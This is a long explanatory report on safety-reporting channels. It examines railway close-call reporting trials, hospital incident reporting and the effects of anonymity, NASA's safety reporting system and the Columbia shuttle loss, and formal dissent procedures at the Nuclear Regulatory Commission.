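### What the immunity covers

Each railway negotiates its own agreement with its unions and the FRA. The railway promises not to discipline workers for the errors the agreement covers. The FRA waives the requirement that the railway withdraw the certificate of an engineer (train driver) who broke certain operating rules. A later waiver does the same for conductors. Without these waivers, the FRA could fine a railway for letting these workers keep their certificates.

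The protection does not cover events that injure someone or cause damage above the level at which railways must report accidents to the FRA, which was $9,200 in 2010. One trial site excluded even minor derailments. NASA refers workers to their own railway's agreement for the conditions of protection, so an engineer who changes employer may have to learn new ones.

Many of the reports were not secret in practice. At the three sites with data, 720 of 1,630 reports (44%) concerned events such as damaged switches, which the worker also had to disclose to the railway to qualify for protection. In these cases a supervisor usually knew who had written to NASA, so the worker depended entirely on the promise not to punish. This was so even if the peer review team never knew, as a speaker quoted on the website of SMART, a rail union, says. The other 910 reports described events such as speeding and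 near collisions that the railway would probably not have heard about otherwise, so confidentiality mattered more to the workers who reported them.

### Results at four railways

The trials covered parts of two freight railways, Union Pacific (from 2007) and Canadian Pacific (2008), and two passenger railways, New Jersey Transit (2009) and Amtrak (2011). Each trial lasted five years and began with between about 350 and 2,500 eligible workers. Ranney and colleagues agreed not to reveal which railway produced which results, so they refer to the sites by number. Sites 1 and 4 were the freight railways.

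| Site | What the evaluators counted | Before, or in periods of little use | With C3RS in use | Areas without C3RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derailments due to human error, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 (down 41%) | 2.15 to 2.35, not a significant change |
| 2 | Derailments due to switches damaged earlier, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 (down 30%) | No data |
| 3 | All yard derailments, per month | 3.2 | 2.6 (down 20%, not significant) | No data |
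| 4 | All derailments, per year | 22 | 15 (down 32%) | 391 to 234 (down 40%) |

Site 2 also had 18% fewer injuries among train and yard staff while it carried out relevant safety measures. Injuries did not fall at Sites 3 and 4, and Site 1 supplied no figures.

Derailments due to human error fell by 41% at Site 4, the same percentage as at Site 1. But they also fell by 39% in the parts of the railway that C3RS did not cover, so the evaluators concluded that the programme had made no difference. A before-and-after comparison alone would have made Site 4 look like a success, and the evaluators had no figures for the uncovered parts of the railway at Sites 2 and 3.

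Site 1 therefore provides the best evidence, since its derailments fell while those at a similar location on the same railway did not. Crews are unlikely to have hidden derailments, because immunity should make them more willing to admit small ones, which would raise the recorded number. However, Site 1 began with more than twice the derailment rate of the other location, so it had more room to improve. It also had another large safety programme for part of the time. The comparison rules out that programme as the cause only if it ran at both locations, which is unclear from the evaluation.

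At Site 2, the evaluators counted a month as high-use if workers sent in at least one report of a damaged switch. They adjusted for snowfall, which was heavier during the trial, and found that derailments returned to their old level when reporting lapsed. They compare the programme to exercise, which works only while people keep it up. But the low-use months comprised almost four years before the trial and only seven scattered months during it, so the analysis mainly compared derailments before and after the trial began.

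Ranney and colleagues also chose some of their measures and dates after asking staff where and when safety had improved, which makes it easier to mistake a chance improvement for an effect. They attribute Site 4's failure to poor implementation, and they had evidence of that, but their implementation score included whether participants thought C3RS was valuable. A site where nothing improved would tend to score badly for that reason alone. C3RS plausibly prevented derailments at Site 1 and perhaps Site 2, but the evidence comes from four railways that volunteered, so the size of the effect is uncertain and another railway could not count on it.

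Speeding was the most common subject of the reports, but the evaluation has no result for it. The usual measure is the number of engineers who lose their certificates, and C3RS lowers that number simply by waiving the penalty.

### Discipline, trust and thin reports

Disciplinary hearings at Site 3 fell by 39%, from 3.3 to 2.0 a month. Staff estimated that each hearing cost about $10,000, so the railway saved about $890,000 over 5.7 years. The drop is weak evidence of improved safety, because a programme that waives punishment will reduce hearings even if nobody works more carefully.

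The share of surveyed workers willing to send in a report rose from half to 83% at Sites 1 and 2 but fell from 82% to 62% at Site 4. Of those unwilling at the end, 55% said that reporting was too much bother, 29% feared punishment and 23% expected nothing to change. Some had reason to fear punishment, because managers at Site 4 disciplined several reporters after disputes about what the agreement protected. One of them lost six months of work over an offence related to his report.

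Yet Site 4 produced by far the most reports, about 3.1 a month for every 100 eligible workers, while the other sites ranged from 0.45 to 1.37. Interviewees complained that some workers treated C3RS as a way to "get out of jail free" and wrote too little for the review team to find a cause. This bears on how much reporting is for self-protection, a question left open in aviation. One site proves little in general, but immunity here seems to have led to many reports with little information in them. Distrust may have made the reports less informative, because a worker who suspects her managers has reason to write only as much as the waiver requires.

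Workers' opinions of their supervisors improved at all four railways, including Site 4, where interviewees saw no benefit from C3RS. Such improvement is evidently not a reliable sign of fewer accidents.

The teams also struggled to get remedies adopted and to tell anyone about them. Managers complained that proposals came without costs or benefits, and team members complained that managers did not explain their decisions. Railways kept poor records of what they had changed, and some workers outside the teams could not name a single improvement, which left them unsure that reporting mattered. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) reported several of the same weaknesses years later, along with slow processing and difficulty keeping reporters' identities secret at small railways. It classified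 43.5% of the remedies that railways had adopted as administrative or organisational, 27.2% as symbolic (a category that normally includes signs and markings), and only 15.5% as engineering changes.

Both freight railways eventually left C3RS. At Site 4, managers and local union officials wanted every member of a crew to report in order to qualify for protection, so that the team would get fuller accounts. The national union objected, and the parties could not agree on new terms. Site 1 considered its trial a success but withdrew a few years later. Its managers and workers doubted that NASA would keep their reports confidential, and the railway feared that the public would recognise it in the de-identified data that the FRA planned to share across the industry. When the evaluation ended in 2017, all eight railways in C3RS carried passengers.

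### The freight railways' promise

In late 2022, the Federal Railroad Administration won its safety advisory committee's approval to expand C3RS nationwide. In February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The next month, all the Class I freight railways, the largest in the country, promised to join C3RS, according to the agency's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026).

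The railways promised to join without settling the terms. Railway Age, a trade magazine, describes a debate over whether NASA or the railways themselves should collect the reports, and what the railways would have to pass on if they did the collecting. A railway that collected its own reports would keep control of embarrassing information. But its workers would have to admit mistakes to the employer that could dismiss them, much as pilots had to report to the FAA, their regulator, before it handed its programme to NASA.

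Repeated errors are harder to handle. At Site 2, a dispute arose over whether to discipline a worker who had reported several close calls in a single day, and one union considered leaving the programme. An employer that forgives every reported error may keep a careless engineer at work. But several errors in one day could be due to fatigue or a confusing track layout, and workers who expect their protection to run out will stop reporting just as a pattern becomes visible. The FAA decided in advance to deny its waiver to pilots with a recent finding of violation. On the railways, the treatment of repeated errors depends on what each employer and its unions can agree.

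In February 2024, Norfolk Southern agreed with the FRA and two unions to create a pilot programme, a smaller commitment than the 2023 promise suggested. Under the agreement, published by SMART (2024), workers are asked to give full accounts in good faith, and the goal is an environment free from repercussions for reporting.

The pilot at an unnamed large freight railway, which the Federal Railroad Administration evaluated in 2026, was also limited, covering engineers and conductors at three terminals for 12 months, later extended to about 18. Workers doubted both the confidentiality and the protection from discipline, and their reports often lacked detail. The railway had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year, so workers had some reason to expect the same of this one. Each terminal had its own review team, which helped with local knowledge but kept lessons from spreading. One team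 replaced some outdated terminology but did not propose the change to other terminals, though it agreed, when the evaluators asked, that they probably had the same problem.

A railway gives up nothing by promising immunity to a worker who reports a near collision it would never have heard about. If it would have found out anyway, it gives up the power to discipline that worker, and may get only a prompter repair and a better explanation in return. When Site 1 considered rejoining, its managers objected to protecting workers for events the railway already knew about. They still wanted to learn from mistakes, and had set up an internal programme to look for causes without the waivers. A national union official told Ranney and colleagues that cameras facing the crew in the cab could weaken railways' interest in C3RS, because managers could watch for errors directly.

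## Incident reporting and speak-up guardians in hospitals

Hospitals are a better place than airlines or railways to measure how much a reporting channel misses, because they keep a detailed record of each patient's care whether or not anyone files a report. Reviewers can search those records for patients who were harmed, then ask the hospital whether its reporting system had recorded the harm. US government inspectors did this for patients discharged in 2008 and again for those discharged in 2018, and both times they found that the hospitals' reporting systems had missed much of the harm.

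### Checking reports against patient records

For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), inspectors at the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) used a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

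Nurses first read the records for signs of possible harm. A case also went to doctors if the patient's bills showed a diagnosis not present on arrival, or if the patient returned to hospital within 30 days. Doctors then reviewed the full records of 420 cases and met as a panel to reach a consensus (HHS OIG, 2022). They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient seriously enough to require treatment.

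The inspectors described each event to the hospital concerned and asked whether any of its incident reporting systems had captured it. They received answers from 189 hospitals about 293 events. Each of these hospitals had a system meant to capture all harm to patients, but the systems had captured only 40 of the events, or 14%. Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported events included the deaths of four patients who bled after receiving blood-thinning drugs.

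Some of this harm was unavoidable, so 14% is not the share of mistakes that staff reported. The true capture rate may have been somewhat higher, because the inspectors asked for reports two years after the events, and some hospitals may have lost them or been unwilling to release them. A review of records can find only what somebody wrote down, and if a nurse notices a wrong dose before giving it, the patient's record may show nothing. The study therefore measured how well hospitals captured harm, and it provides little evidence about near misses, which make up much of what pilots and railway workers report.

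The inspectors repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in 2025 as HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. The table's 2025 figures come from Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* and TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*.

| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
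|---|---|---|
| Harm events on which hospitals gave information | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Missed | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |
| What counted as capture | An entry in an incident reporting system | An entry in an incident reporting system or any other surveillance system |
| Captured events that the hospital investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Events that led to changes | 5 | 11 |

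The two studies counted different things, so the fall from 86% to 49% cannot show that staff became more willing to report. In the second study, hospitals most often found the harm by reviewing medical records (54% of captured events) or monitoring patients in real time (40%), and neither method needs anyone to speak up. TechTarget treats the fall as evidence that hospitals have improved, which may be true, but they may simply have become better at finding harm without staff reports.

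### Why staff did not report the rest

In the 2012 study, the inspectors asked hospital administrators to explain each missing report. For 62% of all events, the administrators thought that staff had not considered the event reportable, for example because they noticed no error or regarded the harm as a known side effect. Another 25% were events that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. The administrators suspected that staff were short of time or assumed that somebody else would file the report, an example of diffusion of responsibility. If staff had reported all of this second group, the capture rate would have risen from 14% to 38%.

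The 2025 study found similar reasons. According to TechTarget, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and in another 20% they could not distinguish the harm from the patient's underlying disease. For 16%, reporting was not standard practice at the hospital. Only 8% were events that the hospital said its systems should have captured.

These answers weaken the case for anonymity, because fear is not among them. A nurse who regards a catheter infection as a normal part of hospital care will not report it, even anonymously. In the 2012 study, staff reported one of 17 events involving catheters, but they reported every patient fall. Falls happen at a definite moment, and hospitals had trained staff to report them. The inspectors therefore recommended a list of reportable events. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators they interviewed had one for its incident reporting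 system.

However, the 2012 explanations for staff silence came from administrators, not from the staff themselves. An administrator can easily see that a nurse was confused about the rules, but is less likely to know that she was afraid of him, and has some reason not to say so. The nurses interviewed in *Exploration of Nurses' Knowledge, Attitudes, and Perceived Barriers towards Medication Error Reporting* expected senior nurses to blame and scold anyone who admitted to a medication error, and one thought her supervisor would watch her more closely. The reporting form asked for their name, signature and contact details, and some said they had not reported errors for that reason and would prefer an anonymous form. Interviews cannot show how common such fear is, but these show that the administrators' list of reasons was incomplete.

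### Whether anonymity raises the number of reports

There is little good evidence on how to get hospital staff to report more incidents. In *Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, Parmelli, Flodgren and colleagues (2012) found four controlled studies. According to the summary in Cochrane's *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?*, reporting rose significantly in two studies but not in the other two, and all four had weaknesses in their methods. The reviewers felt they could not draw any conclusion for practice.

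The most direct comparison of anonymous and ordinary reports comes from a children's hospital in Seattle. For three months in 2003, Taylor, Brownstein and colleagues put an icon for an anonymous report form on the computers of two units, as described in *Evaluation of an Anonymous System to Report Medical Errors in Pediatric Inpatients* (2007). The form covered the event and the patient's outcome but did not record even whether the reporter was a doctor or a nurse. The researchers compared these reports with the incident reports the same units had filed in the same months of the previous four years.

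Staff reported 2.41 errors per 100 patient-days through the anonymous system, against 2.40 in the earlier incident reports (a patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day). But about a third of the earlier reports concerned mislabelled laboratory specimens. The hospital had been running a campaign to record these, and laboratory staff had written most of the reports. Without them, the earlier rate was 1.56, and the anonymous rate was 54% higher (95% confidence interval 26% to 90%).

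Excluding the specimens is reasonable because the campaign had inflated the earlier count with trivial errors, but the main result depends on excluding them. The comparison also omits another 25 errors that some staff reported on the old form during the trial. Counting these favours the new system, bringing the total to 2.87 per 100 patient-days, about a fifth above the earlier rate even with the specimens included.

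The clearest gain was in near misses, which staff reported at three times the earlier rate. In two of these, somebody caught a tenfold overdose of morphine before it reached the child. The numbers for serious errors were too small to show whether reporting had risen. The overall increase in the infant intensive care unit was not statistically significant. Taylor and colleagues suggest that its staff may have had no time to report more, or already have been reporting more fully than staff in the other unit.

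It is also unclear how much of the increase was due to anonymity. The new form was quicker to reach, and the researchers trained staff to use it and kept promoting it during the trial. Taylor and colleagues mention a study by Osmon and others in an adult intensive care unit, where an anonymous paper form produced ten times as many reports as the hospital's usual system. Safety advocates also promoted that form before and during the study, and the usual system had been producing very few reports. Taylor and colleagues came to suspect that having safety advocates on site mattered more than the details of the system. They thought that staff in Seattle still left the vast majority of errors unreported.

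Other large increases are also hard to attribute to anonymity alone. *Anonymous, Non-Punitive Error Reporting Can Boost Reporting Frequency*, an article in Becker's ASC Review, describes a children's practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, that received 216 reports in the two and a half years after it introduced an anonymous system, compared with five in the year before. The practice also promised not to punish anyone and set up a team to analyse each error and recommend changes. Staff who had previously seen no point in reporting may have started because of the team rather than the anonymity. Two regional hospitals in Australia increased reporting by both doctors and nurses by combining education, more ways to report and better feedback, according to *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*.

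### What people choose when they have both options

NASA ran a reporting system for US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, modelled on the aviation one, and researchers in Colorado adapted the same model for doctors' practices. Fernald, Pace and colleagues (2004) describe the Colorado system in *Event Reporting to a Primary Care Patient Safety Reporting System*. Unlike the aviation system, it let people choose between anonymous and confidential reports. It invited staff at 33 practices to report "any event you don't wish to have happen again".

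Anyone who chose the confidential form gave a name, a telephone number and a short description. A researcher then had ten days to call with questions before the system deleted the contact details. Of the 608 relevant reports, 66% were confidential. Nursing staff chose the confidential form for 84% of their reports, compared with 55% for doctors and other clinicians who treat patients independently.

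Most reporters evidently did not fear exposure enough to hide their names from an outside researcher. But the confidential form had other advantages. It was much shorter, because the anonymous one had 17 questions to make up for the missing interview, and each practice received $50 for every interview its staff completed. All 475 participants had also agreed to join a research project, so the most fearful people may have stayed out of it.

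The gap between doctors and nurses is harder to interpret. Doctors may have more to lose, because an error is more likely to involve their own decisions and a patient might sue them over it. They seem at least as cautious as nurses about putting their names to a report, and in hospitals they may also report less often. Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports in the Inspector General's 2012 study, but they also spend more time with patients and so have more chances to notice harm.

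Anonymous reports contained less usable information. Reviewers could not complete their classification for 67% of them, compared with 50% of the confidential reports where an interview took place. Among reports that pointed to a fault in how the practice worked, 44% of the anonymous ones were too vague for reviewers to identify the fault, compared with 23% of those with an interview. Anonymous reports seemed about as good for learning that a kind of error was occurring and how much harm it did.

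Some designers have concluded that hospitals should not offer anonymity. *Development and implementation of a radiation therapy incident learning system* describes a system whose developers refused anonymous reports, partly because investigators would not know whom to question. They also believed that offering anonymity could suggest to staff that reporting was dangerous. They cite earlier guidance that frequent anonymous reports may be a sign that staff expect punishment, although the same guidance recommended allowing them. A hospital that removes the option loses this useful sign. Frightened staff who can no longer report anonymously may report nothing, and managers could easily mistake their silence for an absence of incidents.

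### Too many reports or too few

Carl Macrae, who studies safety in health care and aviation, has criticised health care for collecting too many reports and investigating too few. Hospitals can have too many reports even though they miss most of the harm, because reports can pile up in a few familiar categories. The hospitals in the 2012 study received reports of every fall in the sample but almost none about catheters, so more reports of falls would have taught them little. Some administrators worried that this imbalance drew money towards falls and away from harm that develops more slowly, such as blood clots.

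The figures on what hospitals did with the reports support Macrae more directly. In 2012, hospitals had investigated 28 of the 40 captured events but changed their policies after only five. In the 2025 study, they had investigated about a third of the captured events for which there was enough information. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals that did not investigate often said that the harm was a known complication or could not have been prevented. Staff gave nearly the same reasons for not recording harm in the first place, so the same assumption may discourage both reporting and investigation.

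Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had reported five.

In aviation, experienced NASA analysts decide which reports deserve an investigation. A hospital that tells staff to report everything but lacks the people to sort the reports has left out the most expensive part of that system. It also risks confirming the belief that nothing will happen, which keeps some staff from reporting.

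Defenders of frequent reporting reply that it shows staff trust the hospital enough to admit problems, and that a hospital with few reports deserves more suspicion. If they are right, telling staff to report less would be a mistake, because staff cannot always know in advance which small events matter, and a habit of reporting is easier to keep than to restart.

This is partly true, but the number of reports is a poor measure of trust. Like the charter flight operators, ten of the 34 administrators in the 2012 study had difficulty telling what a change in the count meant. On the American railways, the trial site with by far the most reports was also one where managers had disciplined several people who filed them. The count becomes even less reliable when someone uses it to judge the hospital. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues,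 2015) notes that English regulators used data from the national reporting system to assess hospitals' safety. A manager who expects a high count to look bad has reason to discourage reports, while one who expects it to look good can easily raise it by encouraging reports of trivial events.

The kinds of reports may be more informative than their total number. Near misses are easy to keep quiet about because no patient was harmed, so a rising share of them suggests that people are reporting when they could safely have said nothing. In Seattle, near misses rose from 12.6% to 25.2% of reported errors under the anonymous system.

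### People instead of forms

AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US federal agency, describes a children's intensive care unit where two analysts went round each morning asking nurses, doctors, respiratory therapists and pharmacists about possible harm or mistakes, instead of waiting for them to file reports. The analysts were college graduates preparing for medical school, and an intensive care doctor supervised them. In 15 months they recorded 2,465 events, more than five a day, and the unit began about 158 improvement projects.

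The project had no comparison unit and does not prove that patients became safer. Still, asking people directly addresses several causes of silence that anonymity does not. A nurse who is asked what went wrong overnight cannot assume that a colleague will report it. She does not need to find time for a form, and the analyst can help her decide whether an event counts as harm. But the analyst knows who she is, so the method seems best suited to a unit where people are already fairly comfortable talking about errors.

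England's Freedom to Speak Up scheme also relies on a person, called a guardian, but one whom staff approach when they are worried. The role grew out of the inquiry into Mid Staffordshire, a National Health Service (NHS) hospital trust where patients received appalling care and staff who raised concerns got little response. A guardian listens to a worker's concern, helps her raise it with someone who can act, and can keep her name from her managers if she wants.

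This makes guardians suitable for warnings that don't fit well on an incident form. A nurse may believe that her ward is becoming unsafe because it has too few staff at night, although no patient has yet been harmed. She has no event to report, but a guardian can ask her what she has seen over many shifts and later tell her what the hospital decided. If several nurses separately raise the same worry, the guardian may notice the pattern before they do, and could tell each nurse, without giving names, that others have the same worry.

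The guardian system depends on staff trusting one person, who usually works for the same organisation as the managers they are criticising. Guardians therefore lack the independence that helped NASA win pilots' trust. They are closer to the problem and can discuss it in person, but they cannot order the hospital to make changes such as hiring more nurses.

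## NASA's anonymous safety channel and the loss of Columbia

The NASA Safety Reporting System (NSRS) lets employees of NASA and its contractors warn headquarters about a hazard without revealing their names to NASA. NASA set it up in 1987, after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It was still running when a piece of foam hit the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, in January 2003. Cameras recorded the strike, so nobody needed to report it. Some engineers thought the damage might be serious, but they could not prove it.

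Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. The evening before, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued against the launch in a teleconference with NASA, but their own managers overruled them. The engineers did not need anonymity to object, but a separate route to headquarters might have helped by taking their argument past those managers. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for a stronger safety office, and NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a January 2026 filing, describes the NSRS as one result.

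### From the form to the investigator

For most of the system's history, engineers with a concern filled in a paper form and mailed it to an outside contractor. The contractor removes the engineer's name and sends a transcript to the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance at NASA headquarters. In 2016 NASA explained that the contractor retyped reports to hide the author's handwriting and writing style. NASA calls the system anonymous, but if an engineer gives the contractor her name so that it can ask her questions, her report is confidential rather than anonymous.

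*OSMA Management of NASA Safety Reporting System (NSRS)* (Raynor, 2006) describes the procedure inside headquarters. The contractor telephoned the official in charge of the system before faxing a report, so that he could collect it before anyone else saw it. He then chose an investigator, who normally reported to him every 30 days. Before a case could be closed, the investigator, the safety director of the NASA centre concerned, and a line manager one level above the usual decision-maker all had to sign, and headquarters then had to agree.

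NASA is an outsider in the aviation system, but in the NSRS it is usually the employer or the customer, so it can order a repair. That also gives staff more reason to worry about what NASA might do with their names, and the NSRS offers nothing like the waiver for pilots. NASA also intends the NSRS as a backup and encourages staff to try local channels first, though they may go straight to it. People who give contact details get a case number and can look up the general status of their report on a web page, while those who don't must watch for changes in their workplace.

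Until recently, the NSRS accepted only paper reports. NASA argued in 2016 that people would distrust an electronic form because they knew someone might monitor it. By January 2026, it had added an electronic form, available only from its own network. It warns on its website that every NASA computer is subject to surveillance and suggests that anyone worried about this mail their report instead.

Few people seem to have used the system before Columbia. *Contracting Issues Associated With the NASA Safety Reporting System*, an audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General that is probably from 2002, judging by its number, found that NASA had been paying more than $9,500 a month for 35 months to process one or two reports a month. The auditors suggested cheaper alternatives, including having the aviation system handle the reports. NASA's 2016 filing gives an average of 75 reports a year from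 people who were not civil servants, at least three times the audit's rate. The 2026 filing also assumes 75, so the number may be an estimate that NASA has carried forward. A low count is hard to interpret, because a backup channel should receive few reports if the ordinary channels work.

### Columbia's last flight

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) uses e-mails, logs, recordings and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Foam had broken off on most earlier flights, and NASA's managers had come to regard the damage as a maintenance problem.

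On Friday 17 January, engineers reviewing the launch film noticed the strike. They had never seen such a large piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, and no camera had a clear view of the impact. Bob Page, who led the group, asked the manager Wayne Hale about getting pictures of the wing in orbit, which would have required help from the military. That afternoon, before any analysis had started, senior managers made it known that they saw no safety issue and no need to work on the problem over the holiday weekend.

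Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway. They estimated the damage with Crater, a mathematical model that NASA had checked against debris of up to three cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times larger. The engineer who ran the model had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it for this analysis. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted the result, partly because the model had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces. They had even less data for the carbon panels along the wing's leading edge, where they extrapolated from old tests with ice.

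On Sunday, Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's thermal protection, e-mailed a manager to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, but he never received an answer.

The Mission Management Team, which made the main decisions during the flight, first discussed the strike on Tuesday 21 January. NASA's rules required the team to meet daily, but it met only five times during the flight. Linda Ham, who chaired it, said there was not much anyone could do about damage, so it was not really a factor during the flight. She was more interested in whether the earlier argument for flying despite foam loss had been sound, because the next launch depended on it. In an e-mail that morning, she called the argument "lousy".

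The engineers assessing the damage met the same afternoon, and all supported asking for images. Rocha, who led the group with a colleague from a contractor, wrote to his managers in the engineering division, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He explained that without better pictures, their estimates could range from acceptable to horrible. A contractor's manager had separately asked another NASA official what it would take to get images. That made three requests, and none had gone through the official route to Ham's team. The Board believed that sending Rocha's request through the engineering division helped make it look like something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed.

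On Wednesday 22 January, Hale asked the military to start planning. But the Mission Management Team dismissed the requests, and the engineers took the order to stop as a final refusal. Rocha wrote an e-mail saying that the decision was wrong and bordered on irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but did not send it. He later said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

The engineers presented their analysis in a 40-minute briefing on 24 January, and the version that reached the Mission Management Team took about three minutes. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, participants in these meetings felt pressure to keep quiet unless the discussion turned to their own speciality, and Ham hurried towards the conclusion that the flight was in no danger. The engineers now had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, but they did not have the pictures that could have shown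 this.

Some of them kept worrying. According to slides published by NASA, Rocha tried again, through mission control, to get images, and shuttle management called it "a dead issue". Engineers at another NASA centre stayed after working hours to simulate landings with a burst tyre. On 1 February, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. The foam had made a hole in the leading edge of the wing. The Board later worked out repair and rescue plans that might have saved the crew if NASA had discovered the damage in time.

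According to Spaceflight Now, Ham later told reporters that she had never received a formal request for images, and that anyone who disagreed had been free, even encouraged, to say so. Wald and Schwartz (2003), in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication*, also wrote that she had not known of the three requests. This is hard to reconcile with the Board's finding that her team dismissed them. She may have heard that somebody wanted pictures without learning who, or why. But a chair who announces the answer before hearing the analysis discourages people from disagreeing, even if she tells them they are free to speak.

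Rocha later presented the episode to colleagues at a NASA forum under the title *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown* (2011), but silence was only part of what happened. He had asked in writing twice by the sixth day of the flight, and he held back only after a refusal, when protesting further would have meant going over his managers' heads.

### What an anonymous report could have added

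The Board says little about the NSRS. It found that dissenting opinions had difficulty rising through NASA despite the system, which "supposedly encourages the airing of opinions". It also shared a 2002 task force's concern that some mechanisms might make anonymous reporting harder for workers. Its reconstruction of the flight mentions no NSRS report about the foam. If anyone sent one, it had no visible effect.

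If one of Rocha's colleagues had posted a form on 22 January, it could still have arrived in time, despite the days lost in the post. With luck, it would have reached the contractor by the end of the week, about a week before landing. The 2006 procedure called for urgent handling of reports during a flight, including notifying headquarters directly of a life-threatening concern. Similar rules may have applied in 2003, since the document's history lists only editorial and organisational changes between then and 2006.

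The report's contents would have been a bigger problem. If a report did not explain how and under what circumstances a hazard existed, the contractor had to call its author back. Nobody could explain that for Columbia without pictures of the wing. The author could only have written that the damage might be harmless or fatal and that NASA should find out which.

An official who read this would have wanted to know what the pictures would show and what the crew could do about a hole. Under the 2006 procedure, an investigator had to send such questions to the official in charge, who passed them to the contractor, who contacted the author if she had given her contact details. That may be good enough for a simple factual question, such as which valve is leaking, but two engineers who disagree about how far to trust a model need to discuss it in person, with the numbers in front of them.

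Anonymity would also have given little protection. A small group had asked for the images, all of its members agreed, and Rocha's name was already on the request, so anyone reading the transcript would have known roughly where it came from.

Still, an anonymous report might have helped by reaching an office outside the shuttle programme. According to NASA's slides, Bryan O'Connor, who headed that office, received e-mails about the possible damage. The e-mails were equivocal and confused their readers. A blunt report might have worked better, and people may write more bluntly when they do not have to sign. But the Board found that the safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for money and could not do its own detailed analysis, so O'Connor's staff would have had trouble assessing the possible damage themselves.

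### Dissent under a name

The Board contrasted NASA with the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, whose leaders encourage minority opinions. If nobody offers one, the managers have to examine the decision critically themselves. This shifts some of the burden of raising doubts from nervous engineers to managers. If Ham's team had followed the same rule, the lack of open disagreement at its meetings would have been a reason to examine its decisions more closely.

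The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power stations, has gone further and given its staff formal ways to dissent. In the 2010s it had two. One, the non-concurrence process, covered documents that the agency had not yet issued. For example, an engineer who was asked to approve a safety evaluation, but believed that it understated the risk from an earthquake, could refuse and write down her reasons. Her supervisor then added comments. The manager responsible for the document could still sign it, but had to respond in writing first, so the objection was on record.

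A differing professional opinion challenges a position that the agency has already adopted:

1. The employee describes the position, explains why she thinks it is wrong, and sets out what could happen if the agency keeps it.
2. A senior manager appoints a small panel of people who were not involved in the decision. She can propose candidates for one of the places.
3. The panel interviews her, reviews the evidence and writes a report.
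4. The manager decides and gives her the reasons in writing.
5. If she disagrees, she can appeal, usually to the agency's top staff official.

Michael Peck, formerly the senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear power station in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand them. The panel disagreed, and in 2014 the NRC rejected his appeal. Unlike Rocha, Peck got a reasoned answer from people who had studied his argument. But the process took more than a year, which would have been too slow for Columbia's 16-day flight.

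The non-concurrence process would have suited Columbia better because it comes before the decision. If NASA had required the engineers' signatures on the finding that the foam posed no danger, any of them could have refused to sign and forced Ham's team to explain in writing why it did not want pictures. Objecting would have been part of Rocha's job, so he would not have had to bypass the chain of command.

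### Whether to require a name

Who was speaking mattered at NASA, as it does in other judgements about risk. Columbia's managers relied on Calvin Schomburg, an engineer who told them that any damage to the tiles could wait until after landing. He was not an expert on the carbon panels, and nobody asked whether his confidence extended to them. An unsigned report would have carried little weight against the word of someone the managers knew and trusted, but a signed objection from a specialist in the panels could have shown them that the panels were outside his expertise.

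An author who gives her name can also respond to the first reply by correcting a misunderstanding, providing more evidence, or saying that the reply has persuaded her.

But someone who signs an objection remains associated with it. The NRC's policy forbids retaliation, but it does little to prevent the quiet exclusion that Milliken and colleagues describe. She may also need her manager's support for a promotion long after everyone has forgotten the details of the dispute. Contractors' staff are in a weaker position still, because their employer depends on the agency they are criticising. If every warning had to be signed, some of these people would not report problems, including simple physical faults, for which the reporter's name matters little.

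Signing a warning is also of limited use if nobody has to reply. Rocha was the chief engineer for the part of the shuttle in question and signed his e-mails, but a manager did not answer his first question. An agency that wants engineers to argue openly has to give them a right to an answer, by a deadline that leaves time to act. It can also keep an anonymous channel for people who would otherwise say nothing.

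## Company hotlines, with Boeing as the example

Most large American companies have a hotline where employees can anonymously report fraud, harassment or danger by telephone or online. Congress made these hotlines standard for companies listed on the stock market through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 301 requires the audit committee, the directors who oversee a company's accounts, to set up a procedure for "confidential, anonymous" complaints from employees about accounting or auditing. The section does not cover warnings about dangerous products, but companies usually accept reports on almost any subject through the same hotline.

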